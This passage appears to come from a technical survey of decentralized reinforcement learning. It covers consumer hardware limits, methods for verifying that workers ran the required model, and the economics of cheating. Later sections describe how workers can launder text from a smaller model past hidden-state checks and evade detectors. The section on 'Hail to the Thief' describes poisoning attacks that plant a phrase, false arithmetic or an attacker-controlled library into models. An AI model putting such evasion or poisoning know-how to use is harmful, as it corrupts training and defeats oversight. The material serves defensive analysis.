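| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | Too small | – | – |
| H100 | 80 GB | 14 GB | 9 | 1 |
| Four RTX 3090s | 96 GB | 30 GB | 19 | 3 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (a desktop computer) | 128 GB | 62 GB | 39 | 7 |
| Mac Studio, largest M3 Ultra version | 512 GB | 446 GB | 283 | 51 |

Prime Intellect named four RTX 3090s as a sufficient machine for INTELLECT-2 because three would have had only 72 GB, leaving almost no memory for the cache. In their launch post, Jaghouar and colleagues also describe giving shorter target lengths to workers with less memory. This lets weaker machines take part, but they contribute only the shorter rollouts.

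Macs do well in this table because their CPUs and GPUs share one pool of memory. Geerling notes in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that the DGX Spark and AMD's AI Max+ 395 systems have at most 128 GB, a quarter of what the largest Mac Studio offers.

### Enough memory but too little speed

A machine needs enough memory to run the model, and AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a conference talk by Alex Cheema of EXO Labs, calls this capacity "the admission requirement". Memory speed largely determines how fast the machine then generates text. Each token requires reading all 65.6 GB of QwQ-32B's weights, so dividing the memory speed by that size gives the maximum number of tokens per second for a single text.

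| Machine | Memory speed | Most tokens per second for one text | Least time for 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 51 | 2 minutes |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 819 GB/s | 12 | 8 minutes |
| DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 4 | 24 minutes |

Batching helps, but it can't make up for slow memory. If a DGX Spark writes 39 rollouts of 6,000 tokens together, their caches take up about 31 GB on average. The Spark has to read these caches and the model's weights each time it adds a token to every rollout. That takes at least 0.35 seconds, so it writes at most about 110 tokens per second in total. An H100 with only nine such rollouts could write about 415. The Spark would also take 35 minutes to finish its rollouts, longer than the 21 minutes INTELLECT-2's trainer took to finish a step, while the H100 would take about two. In *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, Raschka similarly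 found the Spark great for writing one text at a time but less suited than an H100 to large batches.

Phones are even less suitable. Cheema estimated that running a model would drain a phone's battery in about an hour, and in his team's experiments the phone became too hot to hold.

### Mixture-of-experts models need all their experts

Mixture-of-experts models do much less arithmetic than their size suggests, but they don't save memory in the same way. The model selects experts separately for each token in each layer that has them, so a worker must have all of them ready.

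Loading experts from disk only when a token needs them is possible but very slow. MiniMax M4, which the Chinese company MiniMax announced in early December 2026, has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token. Even at four bits per weight, those 66 billion take up 33 GB. A good consumer solid-state drive reads about 7 GB per second, so each token could take nearly five seconds and a 6,000-token rollout about eight hours.

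In arithmetic, M4 costs only about twice as much per token as QwQ-32B, which uses all of its weights every time. In memory, it is 84 times as large:

| Model | Weights | Size in BF16 | Size at 4 bits | 80 GB cards needed for BF16 | 32 GB cards needed for 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 33 billion | 66 GB | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion | 212 GB | 53 GB | 3 | 2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 428 billion | 856 GB | 214 GB | 11 | 7 |
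| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 5.5 TB | 1.4 TB | 69 | 43 |

These counts cover only the weights, so a working system needs more cards. M3.1 Flash would fit on a 512 GB Mac at four or even eight bits per weight, but M4 would not fit at either. TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reported that the M3.1 Flash weights came out in October. M4's weights were not yet public in early December, but ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported that MiniMax planned to release them within weeks.

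A volunteer with a 100-megabit-per-second connection would also need about five days to download M4's 5.5 TB. Each later update would take over an hour even if it were a hundred times smaller. By contrast, MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026), which covers the training system behind M4, describes reinforcement learning at the scale of a 10,000-accelerator cluster.

The speedup also shrinks when a worker generates many rollouts at once, because different tokens use different experts and the machine has to read most of the weights. Each token still needs little computation, which suits Macs because they have a lot of memory relative to their computing power.

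### Rounding the weights

The easiest way to fit a model on a smaller machine is to store its weights less precisely. Compared with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights take half the memory and 4-bit weights take a quarter. The machine also generates text faster because it reads less data from memory for each token.

At eight bits, QwQ-32B takes 33 GB, slightly more memory than an RTX 5090 has. At four bits it takes about 16 GB, which leaves room on a 5090 for one full-length rollout or nine rollouts of 6,000 tokens. An RTX 3090 would have about 7.6 GB left, enough for four of the shorter rollouts but not for a full-length one.

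In practice, the saving is somewhat smaller because developers leave the most sensitive parts unrounded. A 4-bit copy of QwQ-32B on Hugging Face leaves several layers unrounded. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes a "4-bit" mixture-of-experts model in which only the experts that the model chooses between are in four bits, while the attention layers and several other parts stay in BF16. Such a model still shrinks a great deal because most of its weights are in the experts.

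A worker that rounds the model's numbers to save memory no longer runs quite the same policy as the trainer, which adds to the mismatch in token probabilities between the two. In Li, Zhou and Lan's number-puzzle experiments, a suitable correction recovered all the accuracy lost by rounding to eight bits.

In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi measured the mismatch for a larger model with 8.3 billion weights. Macs generated rollouts with 8-bit weights, and a trainer with BF16 weights recomputed the probability of each token. For comparison, Miahi repeated the measurement with rollouts generated in BF16 on the trainer's own GPU. Each setup produced about 3.2 million tokens. Neither model had yet been trained further, so staleness did not contribute to the mismatch.

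| Difference between trainer and worker | 8-bit Macs | BF16 on the trainer's GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio outside 0.8–1.2 | 6.5% of tokens | 3.1% of tokens |
| Probabilities more than a factor of two apart | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| Probabilities more than 0.2 apart | 0.08% | 0.03% |

The Macs roughly doubled the mismatch, but serious disagreements stayed rare. Many of the large ratios between the trainer's and the Mac's probabilities came from unlikely tokens. If the Mac gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the trainer gives it 0.0015, the ratio is 15, though the probabilities differ by only 0.0014. Miahi therefore dropped a token only if the probabilities were more than 0.2 apart and the update would have pushed them further apart. The Macs also used different chips and software from the trainer, so rounding may account for only part of the extra mismatch.

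Four-bit weights are a bigger risk because the rounding is much coarser, and neither experiment tested them. Training software is beginning to help with low precision. PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) describes a system for large-scale reinforcement learning whose features include "unified low-precision recipes". On an open network, validators normally treat rounded weights as cheating, so the trainer would also have to allow a particular rounding and check for exactly that.

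### Splitting a model over several machines

Several machines can also split one model between them. One way is to divide every layer among the machines, so that each does part of the arithmetic for every token. They then have to combine their results about twice per layer, or 128 times per token for QwQ-32B. This works between cards in one computer, but if each exchange took 30 milliseconds, a typical delay between two cities, a single token would take almost four seconds.

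The other way to split the model is to give each machine a block of consecutive layers. For QwQ-32B, the first machine sends the second only 5,120 numbers per token, about 10 KB, and the last one returns the chosen token to the first. With three machines and the same 30-millisecond delay, this adds 90 milliseconds per token. Network delay alone would add nine minutes to a 6,000-token rollout and 49 minutes to a full-length one.

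The machines can work on other rollouts during these delays, so total output doesn't have to fall much. But the rollouts arrive later and are staler, and the extra rollouts need more cache. The group is also less reliable than a single machine. If each of the three machines has an independent 10% chance of disconnecting during a rollout, the chance that at least one disconnects is 27%.

Connecting machines with fast cables avoids most of the delay. Geerling linked Mac Studios by Thunderbolt 5 to pool 1.5 TB of memory, which fits the weights of MiniMax M4 at four bits but leaves little room for the cache. However, this setup requires all the Macs to have the same owner and be in the same room.

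In Song and colleagues' test with QwQ-32B, replacing ten H100s with 76 much cheaper 5090s saved little money, and the 5090's small memory helps explain why. A 5090 can't hold the model in BF16, so several cards had to share each copy unless the team rounded the weights. The rollouts ran on Parallax, software designed for splitting models over scattered machines. Together, the 76 cards had three times as much memory as the H100s and about four times the memory bandwidth. Some of the extra capacity made up for time lost while new weights were being sent, so splitting was probably not the only reason the team needed so many cards.

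### Choosing a smaller model

A trainer can avoid all these difficulties by choosing a model that fits on one ordinary machine. Small models are less capable, though they have improved quickly. chetantekur (2026), in *The Model Interface Edge Weekly*, describes Laguna XS.2, a coding model from the company Poolside with 33 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. It runs on a Mac with 36 GB of memory and scored 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

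But running a model for one user takes less memory than producing rollouts with it. At eight bits each, Laguna's weights alone take up about 33 GB of the 36 GB, so a worker would need fewer bits per weight or more memory to generate a batch of rollouts.

### Pluralis's run on 14 Macs

In July 2026, the start-up Pluralis reported a run in which consumer Macs generated every rollout. Erfan Miahi, who also co-wrote the PULSESync paper, described the run in the post that also gave the mismatch measurements. A single Nvidia B200 trained the model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion weights. Seven of the Macs were in Zurich, four in Dublin, two in Paris and one in Toronto.

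The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching 16 million research paper abstracts. Its weights took up 16.9 GB in BF16 but only 9 GB at eight bits, which is small enough for a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Miahi's MacBook had the least memory of any laptop in the fleet, at 18 GB. It could generate eight rollouts at a time while Miahi kept using it, but it crashed at 16.

All traffic passed through online storage, so no Mac had to accept an incoming connection, which home routers often block. The trainer uploaded new weights about every ten minutes, and the Macs downloaded them and uploaded their rollouts. The typical update was 82 MB, about 110 times smaller than the full weights, because only 0.55% of the 8-bit weights had changed. A Mac that joined partway through the run was producing rollouts with current weights after about two minutes.

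Miahi deliberately ran the Macs below their top speed. In tests on an M4 Pro, doubling the batch from 64 to 128 rollouts produced more tokens per second but increased the time per batch from 486 to 978 seconds. The number of rollouts finished per hour did not rise, because the Mac spent more of its time reading search results and earlier conversation. With batches of 64, the M4 Pro finished 485 rollouts per hour, compared with about 370 when it neither kept the cache between an agent's turns nor shared the prompt among the eight rollouts of a group.

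Each training step used 256 rollouts and took about 140 seconds. On average, 51% of the rollouts in a batch were new, and the trainer had already used the rest once or twice. It rejected rollouts more than three weight versions old, and the typical rollout was about two versions, or eight training steps, old. The trainer almost never had to wait for data, and Miahi concluded that 13 or 14 Macs were the right number for one B200.

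After 444 steps, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 29% to 63%. The share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in eight tries rose from 60% to 83%. The trained model therefore succeeded in one attempt about as often as the original did in eight. Much of the improvement probably came from using the search tool, since the share of questions on which the model searched rose from 22% to 83%. In an earlier run, the model had stopped searching and answered from memory. Miahi prevented this by including more questions that required a search.

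Like Miahi and Belilovsky's runs on grail, this is good evidence that a small model learned, though on a narrow task. An answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, so the model may have raised its score by mentioning several possibilities. Miahi also did not repeat the training with rollouts from a data center, so we can't tell whether using the Macs reduced the model's accuracy.

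Miahi reports no costs, but the throughput allows a rough estimate. The trainer used about 58,000 different rollouts from the 14 Macs in around 17 hours, or 240 per Mac per hour. This is half the rate of the M4 Pro in the tests, perhaps because some Macs were weaker and searching made the rollouts longer. Even if all 14 had been M4 Pros, their combined memory speed would have been about 3,800 GB per second, only slightly more than one H100's. The Macs therefore seem to have replaced roughly one data-center GPU. Renting an H100 for 17 hours costs about $50 at the $2.90 an hour that Song and colleagues assume, so the saving was small even if the Macs' owners charged nothing.

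The post identifies the owner of only one machine, Miahi's MacBook. It describes protections against stale rollouts and numerical mismatch but none against dishonest workers, so Pluralis seems to have trusted whoever ran the other machines.

Miahi argues that thousands of Macs could join a run if the model fits on each of them. Every Mac in this system must hold the whole model, so adding more Macs produces more rollouts but doesn't make a larger model possible. Miahi also estimates that Pluralis's systems could reach idle consumer hardware drawing about 8 gigawatts, as much as several of the largest data centers. That total is a poor measure of what the hardware could train, because the memory of each machine still limits the size of the model. Pluralis plans to remove this limit by splitting models over many machines, as it already does for pretraining with Agora.

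## Checking that a rollout came from the right model

A volunteer whose GPU is too small for the policy can run a smaller model, or round the weights more than the trainer allows, and submit the text as genuine. The text may look normal, so before using it, a validator has to check whether the worker ran the required weights at the required precision and chose tokens by the required sampling rule. Statistical checks that need little compute reliably detect a wrong model. The check that INTELLECT-2 relied on most can't establish whether the right model wrote the text, but a later method that fixes the random seed largely solves this problem.

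### Why validators don't repeat the rollout

Running the same prompt again and comparing the two texts fails as a test because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

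A GPU adds up thousands of numbers for each result, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of texts it is generating at once, which affects rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that comes to 0 on one Nvidia GPU, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. Such differences rarely change the choice of token, but when they do, all the text that follows can change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers.

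Repeating every rollout would also require as much hardware as generating it did. Validators instead run the finished text through their own copy of the model and compare the model's internal values with those the worker recorded. The two runs can't diverge into different text because the tokens are already fixed.

Estimates of how much faster checking is than generating vary widely. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking is up to 100 times faster, while Karvonen and colleagues put the usual gain in throughput at 3–5 times. Both may be right, since the gain is largest when a worker generates one text at a time and shrinks with batching.

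### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes the method that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-2. Just before a model chooses a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. Once every 32 tokens, the worker records the values and positions of the 128 largest entries. It ignores the small entries because rounding affects them most. Many of them are what remains after two large numbers nearly cancel out.

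The worker saves space by storing these 128 points as a polynomial. For example, if position 3 has the value 10 and position 5 has the value 14, both points lie on the line y = 2x + 4, so the worker can send 2 and 4 instead of all four numbers. In the same way, 128 points fit a polynomial with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The worker does this arithmetic in whole numbers, using remainders after division by a chosen number, and sending that number takes another two bytes. Each proof is therefore 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the full hidden states of 32 tokens.

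The validator reads the text, finds its own 128 largest entries and puts their positions into the worker's polynomial to get the worker's values. It then compares the exponents and mantissas of each pair of values. The exponent gives the two powers of two that a number lies between, and the mantissa gives its place among the 128 steps between them. The proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the pairs with matching exponents differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

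Ong and colleagues chose these limits from tests on models of 8 to 70 billion weights:

| What differed between worker and validator | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs (an A100 or one or two RTX 4090s) | At most 20 |
| Only the software for the attention layers | At most 28 |
| The prompt (a hidden instruction to praise tacos) | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

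The limit of 38 separates the honest cases from the others by a wide margin. Rounding is harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and BF16 inference, and suggest that a validator may need the same type of GPU and software as the worker to distinguish them reliably. Jaghouar and colleagues nevertheless write that TOPLOC reliably detects rounded models, while Karvonen and colleagues write that its single fixed limit fails to detect them. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same kind of data, and it detected 4-bit weights from a handful of tokens. The proofs therefore seem to contain enough information to detect rounding, and setting separate limits for each model and type of GPU should help.

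In INTELLECT-2, making the proofs slowed the workers by only about 1%, because the CPU built them while the GPU kept generating rollouts. With rollouts averaging 6,000 tokens, the proofs add about 198 MB per round to the workers' combined uploads.

The grail platform uses a similar check. Miahi and Belilovsky describe a four-byte code for every token, computed from the 32 largest entries of the hidden state, with tolerances for hardware differences. They intend it to catch workers using wrong or outdated weights. Outdated weights may be difficult to catch when they are only a step or two behind, because so few of them change visibly. Ong and colleagues list slight training updates among the hardest changes to detect. However, rollouts from slightly outdated weights do little harm to training.

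### Early endings and improbable tokens

INTELLECT-2's validators also checked how the worker had chosen its tokens. Long rollouts take more compute to generate, so a worker might cut them short. Validators accepted a rollout only if it reached the maximum length or ended with the end-of-text token. In the second case, the model also had to give that token a probability above 0.1.

This rule can reject honest rollouts and accept dishonest ones. If the model has a 5% chance of stopping at some point, an honest worker will sometimes stop there, and the validator will reject the rollout. A cheating worker can stop at the first point where the probability exceeds 10%, even though an honest worker might well have continued.

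The other check uses the probabilities the required model gives to every token in the text. In an honest rollout, most of these probabilities are near 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, there is a second cluster near 0, because the smaller model picks some tokens that the required model would hardly ever pick. Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how often this check catches cheating.

### The right activations for someone else's text

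This second check is necessary because TOPLOC has a serious gap, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A worker can generate the text with a small model, run the finished text through the required model once, and record the hidden states, which are genuine and so match the validator's. Song (2026) calls this form of cheating "laundering" in *FlashProve-Next*. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind prove "reconstructability", meaning that the required model produces these hidden states when it processes the text, but not that it generated the text.

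A worker can save time by writing a rollout with a smaller model and then reading it with the required one, because models read tokens much faster than they write them. A 7-billion-weight model would take more than a minute to write 10,000 tokens on an A100, but a worker that cheated this way with a model a tenth of the size could finish in about eight seconds. Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating gains a worker little because running the correct model takes the same computation and memory that the worker was trying to avoid, which is true of the FLOP but not of the time.

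The worker may not need enough memory to hold the whole required model. It could load QwQ-32B's 65.6 GB of weights from a good solid-state drive one layer at a time, in about nine seconds, and process many finished texts during each pass. Someone with a single gaming GPU could therefore generate text with a much smaller model and still produce valid proofs for it.

Checking the token probabilities makes this riskier, but a dishonest worker can adapt. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, until a rounded model's average score matched that of the correct model. Detectors that used the average then did little better than chance. INTELLECT-2's check uses the whole pattern of probabilities, so it should be harder to fool. Still, a worker that has already run the required model could find and replace the tokens that look suspicious before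 submitting the text.

### Sharing the random seed

Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues, removes most of the worker's freedom to choose. Models seem to pick tokens at random, but the software actually gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a seed. Anyone with the same seed gets the same numbers. In a common sampling method, the software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total:

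| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| "thus" | 2.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

With this seed, the worker has to write "thus", although "so" has the higher score. The validator records a gap of 0.4 if the worker submits "so" and zero if it submits "thus". A rounding difference of 0.01 doesn't change the choice here. It can when two totals are almost tied, but then the gap is tiny.

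The validator gets all the scores by processing the text once, then averages the gaps over many tokens. With honest workers, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The worker doesn't have to record or send anything extra.

The table gives AUC values for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model on which cheating was hardest to detect. AUC is the chance that a dishonest sample looks more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

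| What the worker changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used another seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rounded the weights to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rounded the KV cache to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The first row matters most for laundering. Even when the right model generates the text, 100 tokens are enough to detect a wrong seed. Text from a different model should be at least as easy to detect.

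A worker could still draft the text with a small model and use the required model to correct every token that doesn't fit the seed. This is close to speculative decoding, a common and legitimate way to speed up generation. The final text would match an honest worker's, so the trainer would lose nothing. Song considers laundering legitimate if every token in the final text follows the sampling rule. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, some versions of which would require the worker to keep extra records.

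The trainer has to assign the seeds, because a worker that chose its own could try several and submit any of the resulting texts. Each rollout in a GRPO group also needs a different seed, or all the answers would be nearly identical.

Mixed hardware and software are a bigger problem for an open network. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest results from A100 and H200 GPUs varied enough to hide the small change in temperature. When the validator had the same GPU and software as the worker, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Results from an honest worker using a different program to run the model differed from the reference about as much as results from a rounded KV cache did. A trainer would therefore benefit from requiring one program and measuring the normal variation for each type of GPU.

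Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR as a replacement for TOPLOC. It compresses the whole hidden state into a few numbers by a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it can't show which model generated the text, so they recommend using it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

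### Reproducing every bit

A stricter approach is to reproduce the worker's rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most GPU inference is deterministic. The same model on the same type of GPU gave bit-identical results when the software, the batch size and the way the model was split across GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines for integer-rounded weights that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

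A worker therefore has to report its setup and record how many texts it was generating at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia data-center GPU on an ordinary CPU, so the validator doesn't need the same chips. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-weight model, its results matched the GPUs' exactly.

This prevents a cheat from passing off differences as rounding errors, but imitating a GPU is slow. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens a day, for a model with 100 billion active weights, would take about 3 CPUs by a simple count of the arithmetic, and at least ten times as many in practice. The program also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or hardware from other makers, which rules out Macs. A validator that used real GPUs would lose much of the advantage of reading a text instead of generating it, because a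 GPU can round differently in the two cases.

Workers could instead run software whose results don't depend on the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one such system, though the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report very little loss with theirs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how one team used this kind of software to make a whole reinforcement learning run reproducible. Differences in results between GPU types are also shrinking. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software whose linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU.

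Exact matching matters most to an inspector who suspects that a data center is hiding other computations in its output. A trainer needs it less, because rounding too slight to detect with Token-DiFR over thousands of tokens probably does little harm to training.

### Cryptographic proofs

A worker can also attach a mathematical proof that it ran the model correctly. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the hardware, but making one is expensive. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports some of the best figures so far. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, proving a text of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds, 41–50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and cost 6.4 cents. The proof also covers the choice of each token from a fixed seed, so laundered text would fail.

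QwQ-32B was built on the same pretrained model, so these figures show roughly what proofs would have required in INTELLECT-2. A round of 4,096 rollouts averaging 6,000 tokens has about 25 million tokens. Proving all of them would take about 154 GPU hours and cost about $384. The workers would need about 440 of these GPUs to finish within one 21-minute round, in addition to the ones generating text.

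The worker would also have to run a version of the model that uses only integers. On two standard benchmarks, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 points of the originals, so the model remains capable. But in Solberg's test, the integer version and the BF16 model agreed on the most probable token at only 86.3% of positions. The rollouts would therefore come from a somewhat different policy, which adds to the mismatch the trainer has to correct.

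Other systems are improving quickly but are still slow or incomplete. Anthropic's FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 400 billion weights, according to Solberg, but doesn't check sampling. Song puts its proving time at 71–93 times as long as reading the text. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) projects a proving time of about 14 minutes for GPT-2, which has only 0.12 billion weights. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one inference with a 70-billion-weight model took 13.9 hours, even though the final proof covered only 5 of 163 parts.

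Older estimates can make proofs seem even less practical than they were. Ong and colleagues multiplied 986 seconds, the time for an earlier system called zkLLM, by 2,000 tokens to get 23 days. But Solberg finds that Sable is 40–64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, which is only possible if the 986 seconds covered a whole text of about 2,000 tokens, not a single token.

Even a proof that takes only fifty times the compute of running the model is hard to justify for decentralized training. The main advantage of a proof is that the person checking it doesn't need the weights, but the trainer already has them, along with the prompt and the seed, and can check the text by running it through the model.

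### Secure hardware

Some GPUs can use a key built into the chip to sign a statement about the software they are running. The slowdown is modest, about 20% on an H100 according to *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026). But only certain Nvidia chips support this, so requiring it would exclude most of the gaming cards and Macs that make an open network attractive.

Hardware attestation suits a cloud customer better than a trainer who uses strangers' machines. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's document on the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee. A volunteer who owns the GPU can open it and attack it for as long as they like. The signature makes cheating harder, but the trainer still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that the owner lacks the skill or the motive to break the chip.

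### How often to check

Validators don't need to check every rollout, because a worker that cheats often will be caught sooner or later. If a fraction p of its rollouts are fake and the validator checks k of them at random, then:

chance of catching at least one fake = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one rollout in ten is fake, a validator whose checks recognize every fake has a 95% chance of catching the worker within 29 checks. Guo and colleagues calculate that if the check recognizes only 1% of fakes, the validator needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

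Whether cheating pays depends on the penalty as well. Suppose a worker earns r for a rollout that costs c to generate honestly or d to fake. The validator checks a rollout with probability q. If it finds a fake, the worker loses the payment and pays a penalty L. An honest worker makes r − c, while a cheat makes (1 − q)r − qL − d on average. Honesty therefore pays better if

c − d < q(r + L)

The left side is what the cheat saves, and the right side is what the cheat expects to lose. With r = 1, c = 0.8, d = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the condition is 0.7 < 0.1 × (1 + L), so the penalty must be more than six times the payment. More frequent checks allow a smaller penalty:

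| Share of rollouts checked | Penalty needed, in payments |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 13 |
| 10% | More than 6 |
| 20% | More than 2.5 |
| 50% | More than 0.4 |
| Over 70% | None |

These figures assume that the validator recognizes every fake it checks. If it misses half of them, checking 10% of rollouts deters faking only as much as checking 5% perfectly, and the penalty has to rise from 6 payments to 13. Wrongly rejecting honest work matters less. If 1% of checks wrongly fail an honest worker, then with a 10% checking rate and a penalty of 6 payments, that worker loses an average of 0.007 per rollout, out of a profit of 0.2.

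If reading a rollout is 3–5 times as efficient as generating one, validators checking more than 70% of rollouts would need about 14–23% as much computing power as the workers, which is substantial but not unreasonable. If reading is 100 times as efficient, they would need less than 1%. Validators could also use the token probabilities that INTELLECT-2's trainer recomputed for its updates to decide which rollouts to examine more closely. These give only a rough check because they come from newer weights than the worker's.

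### Cheats who rejoin under new names

A penalty works only if the cheat can't escape it. INTELLECT-2's network was open to anyone, so an expelled owner could presumably register again under a new name. The machine would still have the weights on its disk, so starting again would take almost no effort. If expulsion is the only penalty, L is close to zero, and in the example above, cheating is profitable unless the validators check more than 70% of the rollouts.

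One solution is to require a deposit from each worker before it can start. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth more than six payments for each rollout still waiting to be checked. A worker that rejoins under a new name must pay a new deposit. But deposits also discourage honest volunteers, especially if they worry about losing their money to a faulty check.

The trainer can instead hold back payment. Suppose it pays for rollouts in batches of 12, checks each rollout with 10% probability, and pays nothing for the batch if any check fails. An honest worker makes 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 per batch. A worker that fakes all 12 has a 0.9^12, or 28%, chance of escaping detection and makes about 2.2 on average after costs. Faking only some of them earns less. With batches of 20, the honest worker makes 4 and a worker that fakes all 20 makes about 0.4 on average. This works without a deposit,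 even if a cheating worker takes a new name for every batch, because the trainer pays nothing under any name until the batch has passed the checks.

All of these calculations assume that the cheat wants to make money. Someone willing to lose money to damage the model won't be deterred.

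## Harmful rollouts, false rewards and selective submission

A worker that runs the right model can still do damage by adding unwanted content to a correct answer, reporting a false score, or sending only the attempts that suit it. Hidden-state proofs such as TOPLOC can miss all three, because they show only that the right model has processed the text.

| What the worker falsifies | Who gains | Main defense |
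|---|---|---|
| The text | A saboteur who wants the model to pick up a habit, or a paid worker who wants shorter, cheaper rollouts | Check that the policy would have written this text from the assigned seed |
| The score | A saboteur, or a worker whose pay depends on correct answers | Have the trainer or a validator compute the score |
| The choice of what to send | A worker paid for correct answers, a worker avoiding long ones, or a saboteur | Assign prompts and seeds, and keep track of rollouts that never arrive |

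### One score rewards every token

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so text unrelated to the solution gets as much credit in a correct rollout as the reasoning that solved the problem. If a worker adds an advertising slogan to its correct answers, the trainer reinforces the slogan too.

Suppose a dishonest worker wrote three of the 12 rollouts in a group, and all three are correct and contain the slogan. If only one of the nine honest rollouts is correct, the four correct rollouts each have an advantage of +1.41. The slogan appears in three of the four rollouts that the trainer reinforces and in none of the eight that it discourages, so the policy learns to write it. If eight of the nine honest rollouts are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of only +0.30, and eight of the 11 correct rollouts don't contain the slogan. The attack therefore works best while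 the policy still gets most answers wrong.

### Poisoning small models

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) presented what they believe are the first attacks on decentralized GRPO. They trained four models that exchanged rollouts, scored the ones they received and updated their own weights. One model was malicious, so a quarter of the rollouts were too. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and learned either to solve grade-school mathematics problems or to answer mathematics questions by writing Python programs. Each iteration used 32 prompts with 12 rollouts per prompt, and the team repeated every experiment five times.

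The attacker tried to teach the honest models one of four habits: inserting the phrase "Hail to the Thief", claiming that 2 and 2 make 5, writing programs that load a software library the attacker controls, or giving needlessly long answers. The phrase appeared in nearly all of the honest models' answers within about 40 iterations. The code attack succeeded in only just over half of the answers, partly because many programs didn't need any of the library's functions. This is still serious because the attacker could make the library harmful after people had started using the model.

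The two defenses in the table are a check on token probabilities and a second model that acts as a judge.

| Habit | Effect without a defense | Probability check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Nearly 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Attacker's code library | Over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False arithmetic | About 90% of answers | Failed | Habit spread until about iteration 50, then faded |
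| Long answers | More than twice the length | Failed | Failed |

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion weights, though most took longer. In these tests, each honest participant updated its own model, but the weakness comes from the GRPO update, so a central trainer that uses strangers' rollouts has it too.

These attacks may not work as quickly in a larger run. The experiments used a learning rate of 0.00002, about 67 times INTELLECT-2's, so a policy trained like INTELLECT-2 would probably learn harmful behavior much more slowly. QwQ-32B was also already good at mathematics, whereas the small models got many answers wrong at the start.

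The share of malicious rollouts mattered more than the number of malicious machines. The phrase attack failed when the attacker wrote some of the rollouts in every group and the malicious share was very low. With each machine writing whole groups, the false-arithmetic attack hardly weakened as the share fell, because the attacker controlled every rollout in its own groups. That attack also depended on choosing suitable questions.

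INTELLECT-2's workers each seem to have generated whole groups of rollouts, since Jaghouar and colleagues had them report advantages, which can't be computed without all the scores in a group. Splitting each group among many workers would give a single attacker less influence, but the trainer would have to wait for the slowest worker before using the group.

### Checking probabilities or asking a judge

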